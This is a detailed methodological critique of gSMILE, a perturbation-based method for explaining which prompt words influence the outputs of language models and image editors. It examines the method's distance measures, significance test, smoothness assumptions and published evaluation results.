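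### Word Mover's Distance

Word Mover's Distance, or WMD, is the Wasserstein distance applied to the words of two texts. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, built it on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. A text becomes a set of points, one for each distinct word, and each point carries a weight equal to that word's share of the text. WMD is the least total movement that turns one set of points into the other:

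$$\mathrm{WMD} = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{k,l} T_{kl}\, d(w_k, v_l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_l T_{kl} = p_k, \quad \sum_k T_{kl} = q_l$$

Here $d(w_k, v_l)$ is the straight-line distance between word $k$ of the first text and word $l$ of the second, and $T_{kl}$ is the amount of weight that moves from one to the other. The constraints require the weight leaving each word of the first text to total $p_k$ and the weight arriving at each word of the second to total $q_l$. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and "The President greets the press in Chicago". The two sentences share no content words, but each content word in the first has a close counterpart in the second, so the weight moves only a short distance.

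The formula becomes simple when one prompt is the other with a word deleted. In a prompt of $n$ different words, each word carries $1/n$ of the weight, and the deleted word's share moves in equal parts to the remaining words. The input distance is therefore $1/n$ times the average distance between the deleted word and the others. So the distance is larger if the deleted word is unlike the others, and any single deletion gives a small distance in a long prompt. Neither effect has much to do with how important the word is to the model. Kusner and colleagues leave out very common words such as "the" in their illustration. If gSMILE does the same, deleting "the" gives an input distance of zero, and the shortened prompt gets the full weight of 1.

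WMD has more serious weaknesses as a measure of outputs. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) and *Matching Natural Language Sentences with Hierarchical Sentence Factorization* (2018) both point out that it ignores word order, because it treats a sentence as a set of words. The distance between "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" is zero. Embeddings that depend on the surrounding words help only a little. The 2022 paper reports distances of 9.17 and 9.26 for two sentence pairs that fixed embeddings could not tell apart, using embeddings from BERT, an older language model.

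Changing one word also affects the output distance less in a longer answer. Suppose deleting a prompt word changes only "safe" to "dangerous" in a 100-word answer about a medicine. That word carries a hundredth of the weight, so if the two words are 1 apart, the output distance is at most 0.01. A harmless rewording that replaces 40 words with synonyms 0.5 away could produce a distance of up to 0.2. gSMILE would then give a higher score to a prompt word that affects the phrasing than to one that reverses the advice.

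### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with the prompt "Make it snow", deleting "make" adds 0.1 to the output distance, deleting "it" adds nothing, and deleting "snow" adds 0.8. The embedding of "snow" is 1.2 away from those of "make" and "it", which are 0.9 apart, and σ is 0.5. The table leaves out the empty prompt because WMD is undefined when there is no word to move the weight to.

| Prompt | Mask (make, it, snow) | Output distance | Input distance | Weight |
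|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it snow | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Make it | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Make snow | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| It snow | 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Make | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| It | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Snow | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The surrogate 0.9 − 0.1·make − 0·it − 0.8·snow reproduces all seven output distances exactly. The coefficients are negative because keeping an important word keeps the output close to the original. The most important word therefore has the lowest coefficient, whereas in LIME's sentiment example the word that did most to make the review positive had the highest.

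In gSMILE's heatmaps, darker red means more important, but Dehghani and colleagues don't explain how they turn negative coefficients into colours. A scale running from the lowest coefficient to the highest would make "snow" the palest word. Their heatmaps for "What is the meaning of life?" highlight "meaning" and "life", so the program presumably either reverses the signs or takes absolute values.

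Those two rules can produce different heatmaps. Suppose the instruction is "Do not answer in French" and the model answers in English unless the prompt asks for French. Deleting "not" yields a French answer, at a distance of 1 from the original. Deleting "French", or both words, leaves the answer in English, at a distance of roughly 0. With the other words kept and all four versions weighted equally, "not" gets a coefficient of −0.5 and "French" gets +0.5, because keeping "French" moves the answer away from the original on average. Taking absolute values makes the two words equally dark, while reversing the signs makes "not" dark and gives "French" a negative score, which has no obvious color on a scale of reds. A reader needs to know which rule the program uses to interpret the heatmap correctly.

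### What a distance leaves out

An output distance measures how much the output changed but not in what way. If deleting one prompt word makes a story sadder and deleting another makes it funnier, but both deletions produce a distance of 0.4, the two words get the same score. The score also doesn't show which part of the answer changed. A user who wants to know why the third paragraph of a letter sounds rude learns only which prompt words affected the letter as a whole.

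The loss of direction can also distort the size of the scores. Suppose a prompt asks for a "warm but critical" review of a hotel, where "warm" raises the tone of the review by 0.4 and "critical" lowers it by 0.4. LIME could explain this model perfectly if the output score were the tone itself, with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.4. gSMILE records only the distance from the original tone:

| Words kept | Change in tone | Output distance |
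|---|---|---|
| warm, critical | 0 | 0 |
| warm | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| critical | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

If all four versions have equal weight, the best linear surrogate gives both words a coefficient of exactly 0 and predicts a distance of 0.2 for every version, including the original prompt, whose distance from itself is zero by definition. (KernelSHAP would force the surrogate to predict zero there, but gSMILE does not.) If a small σ gives the version without either word almost no weight, both coefficients approach −0.4. So the same two words can look important or irrelevant depending on σ, although the model's tone is a simple sum of their effects.

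A distance is still a reasonable choice when the user has no particular property of the output in mind. It doesn't require a classifier for tone or topic, and it can detect changes that nobody thought to look for. But a user who cares about one property would learn more from a score that measures it.

### Distributions in theory, single answers in practice

The formula for $\Delta_j$ compares two probability distributions over every possible answer, but there are too many possible answers to list when the text is long. The procedure Dehghani and colleagues describe instead generates one answer to the original prompt and one to each altered prompt, then compares the texts.

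These are different quantities. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, deleting a word reverses these shares, and the distance between the two answers is 1. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions is 0.2, because 20% of the probability moves from "yes" to "no". Comparing a single pair of answers gives a distance of either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.52 over many pairs. If the deletion had no effect, the distance between the distributions would be 0, but the average over pairs would still be 0.48. Making the model always return its more likely answer also gives the wrong distance, 1, because the deletion changes that answer from "yes" to "no".

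The paper's formula for comparing single answers can't be computed as written. It treats WMD as a function that turns one text into a list of features, and then compares two such lists entry by entry, but WMD takes two texts and returns a single number. The rest of the paper suggests that gSMILE instead computes the WMD between the two answers directly.

### The significance test

Before fitting the surrogate, gSMILE discards perturbations whose output distance might be due to chance. The test for this takes two groups of values, one for the original output and one for the altered output.

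1. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two groups.
2. Pool all the values.
3. Draw two random groups of the original sizes from the pool and compute the distance between them.
4. Repeat the third step 100,000 times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of random distances that exceed the observed one.

A high p-value means that random groups from the same pool are often as far apart as the real ones. Dehghani and colleagues drop perturbations with high p-values but do not give a cut-off.

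It is unclear what values the groups should contain. If the model gives one answer per prompt and each answer is one point, each group has a single member. Two random draws from the pool then give either the same point twice, at distance 0, or both points, at the observed distance. The 2025 paper counts only random distances above the observed one, so the p-value is always 0 and every perturbation passes. The thesis also counts ties, so the p-value is about 0.5 whenever the outputs differ, and no perturbation passes at any usual cut-off.

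The groups could instead consist of the numbers inside each output's embedding. But those numbers stand for different features and are not repeated measurements of one thing. The test would also ignore which number belongs to which feature, so it would treat the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0) as identical. Testing whether a deletion changed the answer by more than chance would require generating several answers to each prompt and comparing the two sets.

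Even a sound test would be a bad filter, because it removes perturbations based on their output distance, which is the quantity the regression predicts. A deletion that leaves the output unchanged is useful evidence that the deleted words did not matter and that the remaining words were enough. If the filter dropped every prompt with an output distance of 0.1 or less in the "Make it snow" example, only "Make it", "Make" and "It" would remain, and none of them contains "snow". The regression could still recover the coefficients of "make" and "it", but any coefficient for "snow" would fit equally well, although "snow" is the word that matters most.

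With a longer prompt, some versions that contain the key word would probably pass the filter because deleting other words had changed the output. The filter would then usually weaken the key word's coefficient without erasing it. But the extreme case is plausible, since the thesis shows edits by Instruct-Pix2Pix, an image-editing model, in which instructions with "snowing" produce snowy scenes and instructions without it do not. Keeping every perturbation and averaging several outputs for each would be safer.

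### Does smoothness justify a linear surrogate?

Dehghani and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect a linear surrogate to work. They define a shift function $f(x, \hat{x})$, which is the output distance between the answers to two prompts, and assume that the model is Lipschitz continuous. This means that there is a constant $L$ such that a change in the input never changes the output by more than $L$ times as much. It follows that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous too. They then approximate $f$ near the original prompt by its value plus its slope times the change in the prompt:

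$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot (x' - x)$$

This last step requires $f$ to have a slope at the original prompt, which Lipschitz continuity does not guarantee. The thesis cites "the differentiability of Lipschitz functions", but the absolute value $|t|$ is Lipschitz continuous with $L = 1$ and has a corner, and therefore no slope, at $t = 0$. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that a Lipschitz function on ordinary continuous space has a slope almost everywhere, but the original prompt is likely to be an exception here.

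The reason is that $f$ is a distance from the original output. It is zero at the original prompt and never negative, so the original prompt is a minimum. If $f$ has a slope there, the slope is zero, and the approximation predicts that small changes to the prompt have no effect. If $f$ has a corner there, as in the hotel example, it has no slope to use. In either case, the formula does not give the scores that gSMILE reports.

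Prompts are also discrete. No prompt lies halfway between "Make it snow" and "Make it", so the method never tests what happens as changes become arbitrarily small. On a finite set of different prompts, every function with finite values is Lipschitz continuous for a large enough $L$. The assumption is therefore informative only if $L$ is small, and Dehghani and colleagues do not show that it is. They acknowledge as a limitation that deleting a token can change the output disproportionately to the change in meaning, which challenges the assumption of local smoothness. They also cite a bound on the Wasserstein distance in terms of changes in probability. The bound is correct, but it only limits how large the output distance can be and gives no reason to expect that distance to be linear in the masks.

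The linear regression is still justified as a summary, because least squares finds the best linear fit to any set of numbers, whether or not a smooth function produced them. If the regression used every possible mask with equal weight, a word's coefficient would be the average change in output distance from keeping that word rather than deleting it, taken over all combinations of the other words. Locality weights give prompts with fewer deletions more influence on this average. A coefficient of −0.8 for "snow" therefore describes the average effect of keeping the word across these altered prompts, but it does not measure the model's sensitivity to small changes in meaning or predict the effect of replacing "snow" with "sleet".

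The surrogate's summary is accurate when the effects of deletions add up, as they might if one word controls the topic of an answer and another its length. It is poor when effects cancel, or when one deletion has already changed the answer so much that a second can hardly change it further. Experiments are needed to check whether the surrogate fits, and R² can reveal these failures in individual cases.

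### The version for image editing

For image editing, the model receives a picture and an instruction. gSMILE keeps the picture fixed and deletes words from the instruction. If $\alpha$ is the picture and $\phi$ the editing model, the method compares

$$\phi(x, \alpha) \quad \text{with} \quad \phi(\hat{x}_j, \alpha)$$

The baseline is the picture edited with the full instruction, not the unedited picture. The masks, the WMD between instructions, the weights and the regression are the same as for text. The thesis applies the method to Instruct-Pix2Pix, Img2Img-Turbo and Diffusers-Inpaint. *From Machine Learning to Generative AI* lists a notebook that uses the method to explain image editing by Google's Gemini.

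The method never changes the picture, so it gives no score to anything in it, but the scores for the words still depend on the picture. If the picture already shows a snowy street, deleting "snow" from the instruction may change little, and the word will look unimportant. The same word may get the highest score if the picture shows a beach in July.

gSMILE compares two edited pictures by converting each into an embedding with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labelled data. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* uses embeddings because comparing pixels may reflect only surface features such as colour. Embeddings suit an instruction such as "Make it snow", where the exact position of each snowflake is irrelevant. They are less suitable for "Make the sky slightly pinker", where the user wants only the colour to change. A change that barely alters the embedding will produce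 a low score, even if it is obvious to the user.

The thesis then takes the Wasserstein distance between embeddings, but its equations don't specify how this applies to two individual pictures. If each picture is one point, the Wasserstein distance is just the ordinary distance between the two points. If the thesis treats the numbers in each embedding as a sample, the distance ignores which number belongs to which feature, as in the significance test. Comparing many small regions of each picture would give real distributions, but it would ignore where each region was.

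The thesis includes a two-dimensional map of image embeddings as evidence that a linear surrogate suits this task. Pictures made with the keywords "sunny", "rainy", "foggy", "snowy" and "night" form separate clusters, away from pictures made without a keyword. This makes it plausible that the surrogate can detect whether a keyword was present, since a single on-or-off variable can capture a jump from one cluster to another. The map is weaker evidence for instructions where several words matter, because separate clusters do not show whether the effects of those words are additive.

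The choice of altered instructions also limits what the scores cover. Image-editing models can miscount objects or put them in the wrong place, and the thesis recommends avoiding such problems by carefully selecting the altered instructions and restricting their range. This makes the output distances less erratic, but a user who wants to know why a model drew four birds instead of three needs an explanation for the kind of instruction this selection would exclude.

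## How good is the evidence for SMILE on generative models?

Nearly all the evidence for gSMILE comes from the group that developed it. Dehghani and colleagues tested it on three language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Picov and Goru (2026) ran an outside comparison on gpt-4o-mini in *RoPE-LIME*. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may respond differently to missing words. But most of the problems below come from the design of the tests, so they would remain with any model.

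The table shows the main results for text. The last column is the standard deviation of the words' scores over ten runs on one prompt.

| Model | AUROC against keywords | F1 against keywords | Published benchmark score | Jaccard index after a trivial addition | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.066 |
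| Claude 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.033 |

### Agreement with human keywords

For the accuracy test, Dehghani and colleagues took ten prompts with variations, ran 64 perturbations on each, and labelled every word as a keyword or not. In "What is the meaning of life?", the keywords are "meaning" and "life". They computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen keyword gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other word. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.5.

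An AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 means that gSMILE usually ranked the researchers' keywords above the other words. This tests plausibility, because the labels reflect which words people expect to matter. gSMILE's measures come from a 2020 benchmark that, as Mohammadi and Aslansefat explain, compared attributions with a known reference, but nobody has such a reference for Claude 2.1.

A high AUROC is also easy to get on prompts like this one, where the keywords are content words surrounded by "is", "the" and "of". A method could score each word by its number of letters, without querying a model. "Meaning" would get 7, "life" and "What" would each get 4, and the other three words would get 2 or 3. Counting the tie between "life" and "What" as half, the AUROC would be 0.94. Dehghani and colleagues report neither a baseline like this nor LIME's accuracy.

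They do draw conclusions about the language models, crediting Claude 2.1 with "a more semantically precise and reliable attribution pattern". But the gap in AUROC, 0.84 against 0.88, is small for ten prompts. A prompt with two keywords and four other words has eight pairs of a keyword and another word, and each pair ranked in the wrong order lowers that prompt's AUROC by 0.125. If all ten prompts were that short, the gap would come from about three pairs out of 80. Llama's low F1 is also hard to interpret. F1 combines the share of highlighted words that are keywords with the share of keywords that the method highlights, so it depends on the cut-off score for highlighting a word. Llama's AUROC equals GPT-3.5's, so its low F1 may be due to the cut-off.

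gSMILE did much worse in the outside test. Picov and Goru took 50 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and labelled the five most influential words in each. With 60 perturbations per question on gpt-4o-mini, gSMILE's average AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than random ranking. The standard deviation across questions was 0.18, so the average lies about 2.7 standard errors below 0.5, and an unlucky choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Pure noise would not explain it either, since noise gives 0.5 on average. Something must have pushed the unlabelled words up the ranking. One possibility is that deleting a small word such as "which" turned a question into a fragment and changed the form of the whole answer.

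Picov and Goru's method, RoPE-LIME, scored 0.56. It keeps the original answer from gpt-4o-mini and uses a smaller open model, Qwen-8B, to estimate how likely that answer is under each altered prompt. They were promoting a competitor to gSMILE, and their labels also measure plausibility, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more faithful. They describe the set-up as a replication of the gSMILE protocol, but Dehghani and colleagues published no scores for MMLU, only heatmaps for selected questions. Still, the result suggests that the high AUROCs on ten simple prompts may not hold for ordinary exam questions.

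### The faithfulness correlation

To measure faithfulness, Dehghani and colleagues correlated a published benchmark score for each of the three models with the AUROCs in the table, and found a correlation of 0.994. They conclude that faithfulness can serve as "a practical proxy for overall model reliability".

The reasoning seems to be that better models rely on more sensible words, so a faithful method should give more sensible-looking explanations for them. But an unfaithful method could produce the same correlation. For example, a better model may give steadier answers to prompts with missing words, which would make the scores less noisy and move the keywords up the ranking, whatever the model relied on when it answered the full prompt. A faithful method could also fail the test, because if a strong model relied on an odd word, a faithful explanation would highlight that word, which would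 lower the AUROC and weaken the correlation. A proper test has to compare each explanation with the model's behaviour, for instance by removing the top-ranked words and checking how much the answer changes.

The correlation is also weak evidence because it is calculated from only three models. Two of the AUROCs are equal, so the correlation only reflects that Claude 2.1 was higher on both measures and that the other two models had similar benchmark scores. The standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for this correlation, and about 0.4 for the correlations with the other two accuracy measures, which are both about 0.80.

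The benchmark scores are not comparable either. The figure for GPT-3.5 is an MMLU score, the one for Llama is an average from the testing company Vals.ai, and the one for Claude comes from Anthropic's model card. If a common benchmark had given Llama 0.80 instead of 0.69, the correlation would have been 0.37. Dehghani's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, contains the same AUROCs but leaves out the correlation.

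### Stability and repeatability

According to the thesis, Dehghani and colleagues tested stability by adding three asterisks to each of ten prompts. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. Two sets of equal size with an index of 0.45 share 62% of their words, so adding the asterisks changed nearly four in ten of the important words for Llama and Claude.

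How bad this is depends on how many words count as important, which the paper does not specify. If a method picked three words out of six at random each time, its average index would be 0.37, not far below Claude's 0.44. With two words out of six, it would be 0.24.

The test also lacks a control. Running the analysis twice on the same prompt might also have changed some of the important words, because the masks and the model's answers can vary. The results fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 had the most stable and the most repeatable scores. Computing the Jaccard index between two runs without the asterisks would show how much of the change the asterisks caused.

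Dehghani and colleagues repeated the analysis on an unchanged prompt, but only for "What is the meaning of life?". Over ten runs with 64 perturbations each, the standard deviation of the words' scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. GPT-3.5's scores barely changed, but whether Llama's 0.066 is large depends on the gaps between the words' scores, which the paper does not list. That much variation would hardly matter if "meaning" and "life" scored 0.5 above the other words, but it could change the ranking from run to run if they scored only 0.05 above.

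A six-word prompt is also an easy case because it has only 64 possible masks, so different runs use many of the same ones. If every mask is equally likely, 64 draws include about 41 different masks. With a twenty-word prompt, two runs of 64 draws would share almost none. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how much the explanation of a longer prompt would vary with the random choice of masks.

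Dehghani and colleagues conclude that gSMILE produced "more stable and repeatable attributions" than LIME and BayLIME, but no table in the paper compares the three methods on stability or repeatability. They cite their stability results to justify gSMILE's longer running time, but those results compare three language models that gSMILE explained and include no other explanation method. They also claim greater robustness to adversarial changes, relying on the original SMILE paper's evidence from prediction models.

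### How well the surrogate fits

They tested surrogate fidelity more thoroughly than any other property. They fitted surrogates for "What is the meaning of life?" with four different numbers of perturbations. The table gives each surrogate's weighted R² and the expected number of different masks if all 64 are equally likely.

| Perturbations | Expected different masks | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
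|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 41 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 55 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 63 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

(Another table in the paper lists 0.70 for Claude at 32 perturbations.) Dehghani and colleagues interpret the drop as a trade-off in which more perturbations improve the local fit but "dilute global attribution patterns". They recommend 64 to 128 perturbations as a balance.

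Overfitting is a more likely explanation for at least part of the drop. A surrogate for six words has six coefficients and a constant, so with seven suitable masks it would fit the data perfectly even if the output distances were random. With 32 masks of equal weight, random distances would give an average R² of 6/31, or 0.19, and with 256 they would give 0.02. Dehghani and colleagues tested each surrogate on the masks used to fit it, so their R² values at 32 perturbations are too high. Geo-SMILE avoids this by testing on separate masks.

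The paper also reports an adjusted R², which corrects for the number of words and perturbations:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{N-1}{N-p-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of perturbations and $p$ is the number of words. For GPT-3.5 at 32 perturbations, the plain R² is 0.7104 and the adjusted R² is 0.6409, which is consistent with $p = 6$. The adjusted R² still falls to 0.41 at 256 perturbations, but the correction is probably too small. It treats all 32 masks as equally informative, but the locality weights give most of the influence to masks with few deletions. If the fit depended on about 12 masks, random distances would give an R² of about 0.55.

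The error figures also indicate that something besides the number of perturbations changed between the experiments, perhaps the way the program scaled the distances. Dividing the weighted squared error by $1 - R^2$ gives the variance of the output distances, which is the variation the surrogate has to explain. Between 32 and 256 perturbations, this variance fell by a factor of about 7 for GPT-3.5, 16 for Llama and 5 for Claude. It should have stayed roughly the same, because all the masks come from the same pool of 64. So neither the falling R² nor the falling error can safely be attributed to the number of perturbations.

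With 256 perturbations and only 64 possible masks, each mask occurs four times on average. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the repeats add no information, and the R² measures how well a linear surrogate fits nearly every possible version of the prompt. An R² of 0.24 would then mean that the word scores don't explain about three quarters of the variation. If the answers vary, some of the unexplained variation is random and no surrogate could predict it. Comparing answers to the same mask could separate these causes, because differences between them can't come from the deleted words. Dehghani and colleagues do not make this comparison. Random masks are also unnecessary for a prompt this short, since using each of the 64 masks once would cover every version with a quarter of the queries.

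### Can R² choose a distance?

gSMILE uses Word Mover's Distance (WMD) for both prompts and answers because that combination had the highest R² in a comparison on GPT-3.5. The paper gives the number of perturbations as 30, although the adjusted R² values fit 32.

| Distance between prompts | Distance between answers | Weighted R² | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.32 | 0.0172 |
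| Cosine | WMD | 0.42 | 0.0216 |
| WMD | Cosine | 0.40 | 0.0048 |
| WMD | WMD | 0.71 | 0.0388 |

The comparison can't show that WMD gives better explanations, because changing the distance measure changes the score that the surrogate has to predict. If the score were the number of words deleted from the prompt, a linear surrogate would predict it perfectly, with an R² of 1, but the explanation would contain no information about the model. A high R² shows that the score is easy to predict from the masks, but the score may still miss important changes in the answer.

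The squared errors don't allow a fair comparison either, because WMD and cosine distance have different scales. Using WMD for both prompts and answers gives the largest squared error of the four combinations, eight times that of using WMD for prompts and cosine distance for answers.

When two rows use the same distance between answers, their surrogates do predict the same quantity. With WMD for answers, R² was 0.42 when cosine distance set the locality weights and 0.71 when WMD did. But those weights also determine how much each error counts towards R², so the two values aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison would test both surrogates on the same new masks with the same weights.

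Sampling alone could also explain much of the difference. When Dehghani and colleagues used 64 perturbations, the winning combination's R² fell from 0.71 to 0.34, close to the 0.32 from using cosine distance for both. Choosing between distances would require many prompts and independent evidence of which words the model used.

### Tests on image editors

In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani applied the same measures to three image editors. One accuracy test used ten instructions on one picture, and the other used one instruction on ten pictures, with 30 perturbations each.

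| Editor | AUROC, ten instructions | AUROC, ten pictures | Weighted R², 64 perturbations | Jaccard index after a trivial addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because all ten pictures had the same instruction. If that instruction was "Transform the weather to make it snowing" and "snowing" was the only keyword, a method that always scored the last word highest would also get 1.00.

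The thesis also reports the share of words that gSMILE correctly classified as keywords or non-keywords. For the ten pictures, these shares exactly match 67, 58 and 54 correct answers out of 70, which suggests that the instruction had seven words. If only one of those words was a keyword, a method that never highlighted anything would get 60 out of 70, or 0.86, which is higher than gSMILE's results for Img2Img-Turbo (0.83) and Diffusers-Inpaint (0.77).

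The AUROC for Diffusers-Inpaint may be low because the editor responds to "snowing" and gSMILE failed to detect it, or because the editor largely ignores the word, in which case a faithful explanation should give the word a low score. The thesis attributes the low R² to the editor's poor performance and does not calculate fidelity for this editor in the other experiments. That may be right, but the AUROC can't confirm it. One could check by counting how often snow appears in the pictures with and without the word.

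The stability results are odd. Dehghani added "###" to ten instructions, and the Jaccard index was 0.85 for all three editors, even though the surrogate for Diffusers-Inpaint had an adjusted R² of only 0.02. With such a poor fit, its word scores should be mostly noise and change easily. Perhaps the program used the same masks and random settings before and after, so the noise repeated. Whatever the reason, a surrogate can reach a Jaccard index of 0.85 without fitting the editor.

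The thesis measures repeatability over 1,000 repetitions with 30 perturbations each. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.127 for Instruct-Pix2Pix and 0.008 for Img2Img-Turbo. For Diffusers-Inpaint, the table lists a variance of 0.0776 and a standard deviation of 0.0060. These two numbers are almost certainly swapped, because variance is the square of the standard deviation and 0.0776 squared is 0.0060. Correcting the swap moves Diffusers-Inpaint from the most repeatable of the three models to second. Instruct-Pix2Pix, which had the best accuracy, is still the least repeatable.

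At the speeds reported elsewhere in the thesis, 30,000 edits with Instruct-Pix2Pix would take nearly six days. It would have been much quicker to edit the picture once for each of the 128 possible masks and reuse the results. If Dehghani did this, the standard deviation reflects only the choice of masks, not any randomness in the editor.

Fidelity was higher for image editing than for text. With 256 perturbations, enough to use each mask twice on average, R² was 0.51 for Instruct-Pix2Pix and 0.60 for Img2Img-Turbo. This makes sense if one word, such as "snowing", controls most of the edit. The comparison of distances is less reliable. Using the Wasserstein distance for both text and images gave an R² of 0.95 with 30 perturbations, but in another table the R² is 0.78 with 32 perturbations and the same editor, surrogate type and distance. Two other rows, which swap the distances for text and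 images, agree to within 0.0001 on five measures, which would be very unlikely if both came from real experiments.

The image-editing experiments only explain how the editors respond to instructions, and none involves a driving or medical system. Dehghani and colleagues still present the findings in their 2024 paper on image editing as encouraging for critical uses such as healthcare and autonomous driving. The thesis does borrow a scheme from the testing of automated driving systems to organise its instructions, which change the weather, the time of day or the people in a picture.

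### Gender in the prompt

Dehghani and colleagues also use gSMILE's heatmaps to draw conclusions about model behavior. They compared "What is the meaning of life?" with two versions that add "from men's perspective" and "from women's perspective". GPT-3.5 gave more weight to "women" than to "men", the model labeled Claude 3.5 was more even, and Llama varied. They see the difference in weight as a sign of an association that could bias the model's reasoning. The numerical tests used Claude 2.1 instead of Claude 3.5.

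A higher score for "women" means that deleting the word changed the answer more. That could reveal a bias, for instance if the model's default answer takes a male point of view. It could also mean that the answer about women was longer or used more varied vocabulary, and the output distance can't be used to distinguish these explanations. The two scores come from separate regressions on different prompts, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. On the simpler prompt, Llama's scores had a standard deviation of 0.066 between runs, so some difference would appear by chance.

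A convincing test for bias would require running many pairs of prompts repeatedly and reading the answers. Heatmaps could help choose which pairs to examine, but the evidence of bias would have to come from the answers.

The practical advice is also doubtful. Dehghani and colleagues suggest avoiding gendered words so that the model concentrates on the core of the question. But a user who asks for a women's perspective wants the word "women's" to affect the answer, and a high score for it may just mean that the model followed the instruction.

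### Which words make a prompt effective?

Small changes in wording can affect how well a model performs. Dehghani and colleagues cite OPRO, a Google project that searched for effective instructions. In that project, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" gave 80.2% accuracy on a set of maths problems, compared with 71.8% for a simpler step-by-step instruction. Dehghani and colleagues hoped that gSMILE could show which words were responsible for such gains, and applied it to two other instructions from the project.

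The first instruction begins "A small quantity of arithmetic and a logical approach". With 1,024 perturbations on GPT-3.5, the highest-scoring words were "arithmetic", "approach" and "solution". The instruction quoted in the paper doesn't contain "solution". It ends with "solve this problem", so the researchers may have tested a different version. For the second instruction, tested on GPT-4, the highest-scoring words were "numerical", "command" and "answer".

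These scores measure how much the model's text changes when a word is missing, whereas OPRO measured how many problems the model solved, so the scores do not explain why the instructions work. Deleting "arithmetic" might change every sentence of a solution but leave the final number correct, while deleting a less prominent word might change one step and make the number wrong. One could find out which words help by deleting each in turn, running the shortened instruction on several hundred problems and comparing the accuracy. gSMILE could do something similar if the output score were the share of correct answers, though it would need much more computation. The experiment also did not test ineffective instructions, in which mathematical nouns might get high scores too.

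The thesis reaches a similar conclusion about image editing. It compares different wordings of the same edit request across ten pictures and finds that nouns and adjectives gave more consistent results than "-ing" forms and phrases such as "make it". This is useful to people who write such instructions, but the thesis describes the analysis as using LIME, so it is unclear whether gSMILE contributed.

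### Reasoning paths and attribution graphs

The most ambitious claim is that gSMILE shows how a model reasons. Dehghani and colleagues place a gSMILE heatmap for GPT-3.5 next to one of Anthropic's attribution graphs for the same prompt. An attribution graph traces how concepts inside a model influence each other as it produces an answer, and building one requires access to the model's internals. Dehghani and colleagues write that in this example, gSMILE's interpretability "matches or surpasses industry standards".

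The two methods provide different information. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". Deleting words from the prompt could show that the answer depends on "capital" and "Dallas", but not whether the model first identified Texas or went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", because both routes could produce the same answer to every altered prompt. Researchers can use an attribution graph to try to distinguish these routes by looking for an internal representation of Texas.

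Dehghani and colleagues say that gSMILE also produces a diagram of the reasoning flow. However, the algorithm they describe ends with one coefficient per word. It does not identify intermediate steps or their order, so any such diagram needs information from another source. In a caption, they write that the attribution graph shows the reasoning path while gSMILE shows the importance of the words.

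The paper also concludes that gSMILE's stability and fidelity are comparable to those of tools with access to a model's internals, but it doesn't measure either property for attribution graphs. The comparison consists of one example with two different models and includes no number that could be used to judge which explanation was better.

Dehghani and colleagues also ran an experiment that was not black-box. They extracted attention values (numbers that control how much the model draws on each word when processing the others) from the last layer of an unnamed language model, and compared the values for "meaning" and "life" in ten differently worded prompts. "Life" tended to have the higher value in commands, while "meaning" often had an equal or higher value in questions. This provides no evidence about gSMILE, which does not use attention values and cannot access them in a closed model.

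### Access, limitations and cost

The case for gSMILE is stronger when the alternative is no explanation at all. Dehghani and colleagues point out that people who use a model through an API (an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers) cannot build an attribution graph, whereas gSMILE needs only the answers. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* makes a similar case for applying older attribution methods to language models. It also warns that explanations become rougher when an API does not reveal the probabilities of the model's words, because a method then misses any change too small to alter the chosen word. The need for a black-box method is a good reason to develop gSMILE, though LIME and KernelSHAP can also meet it with a suitable output score.

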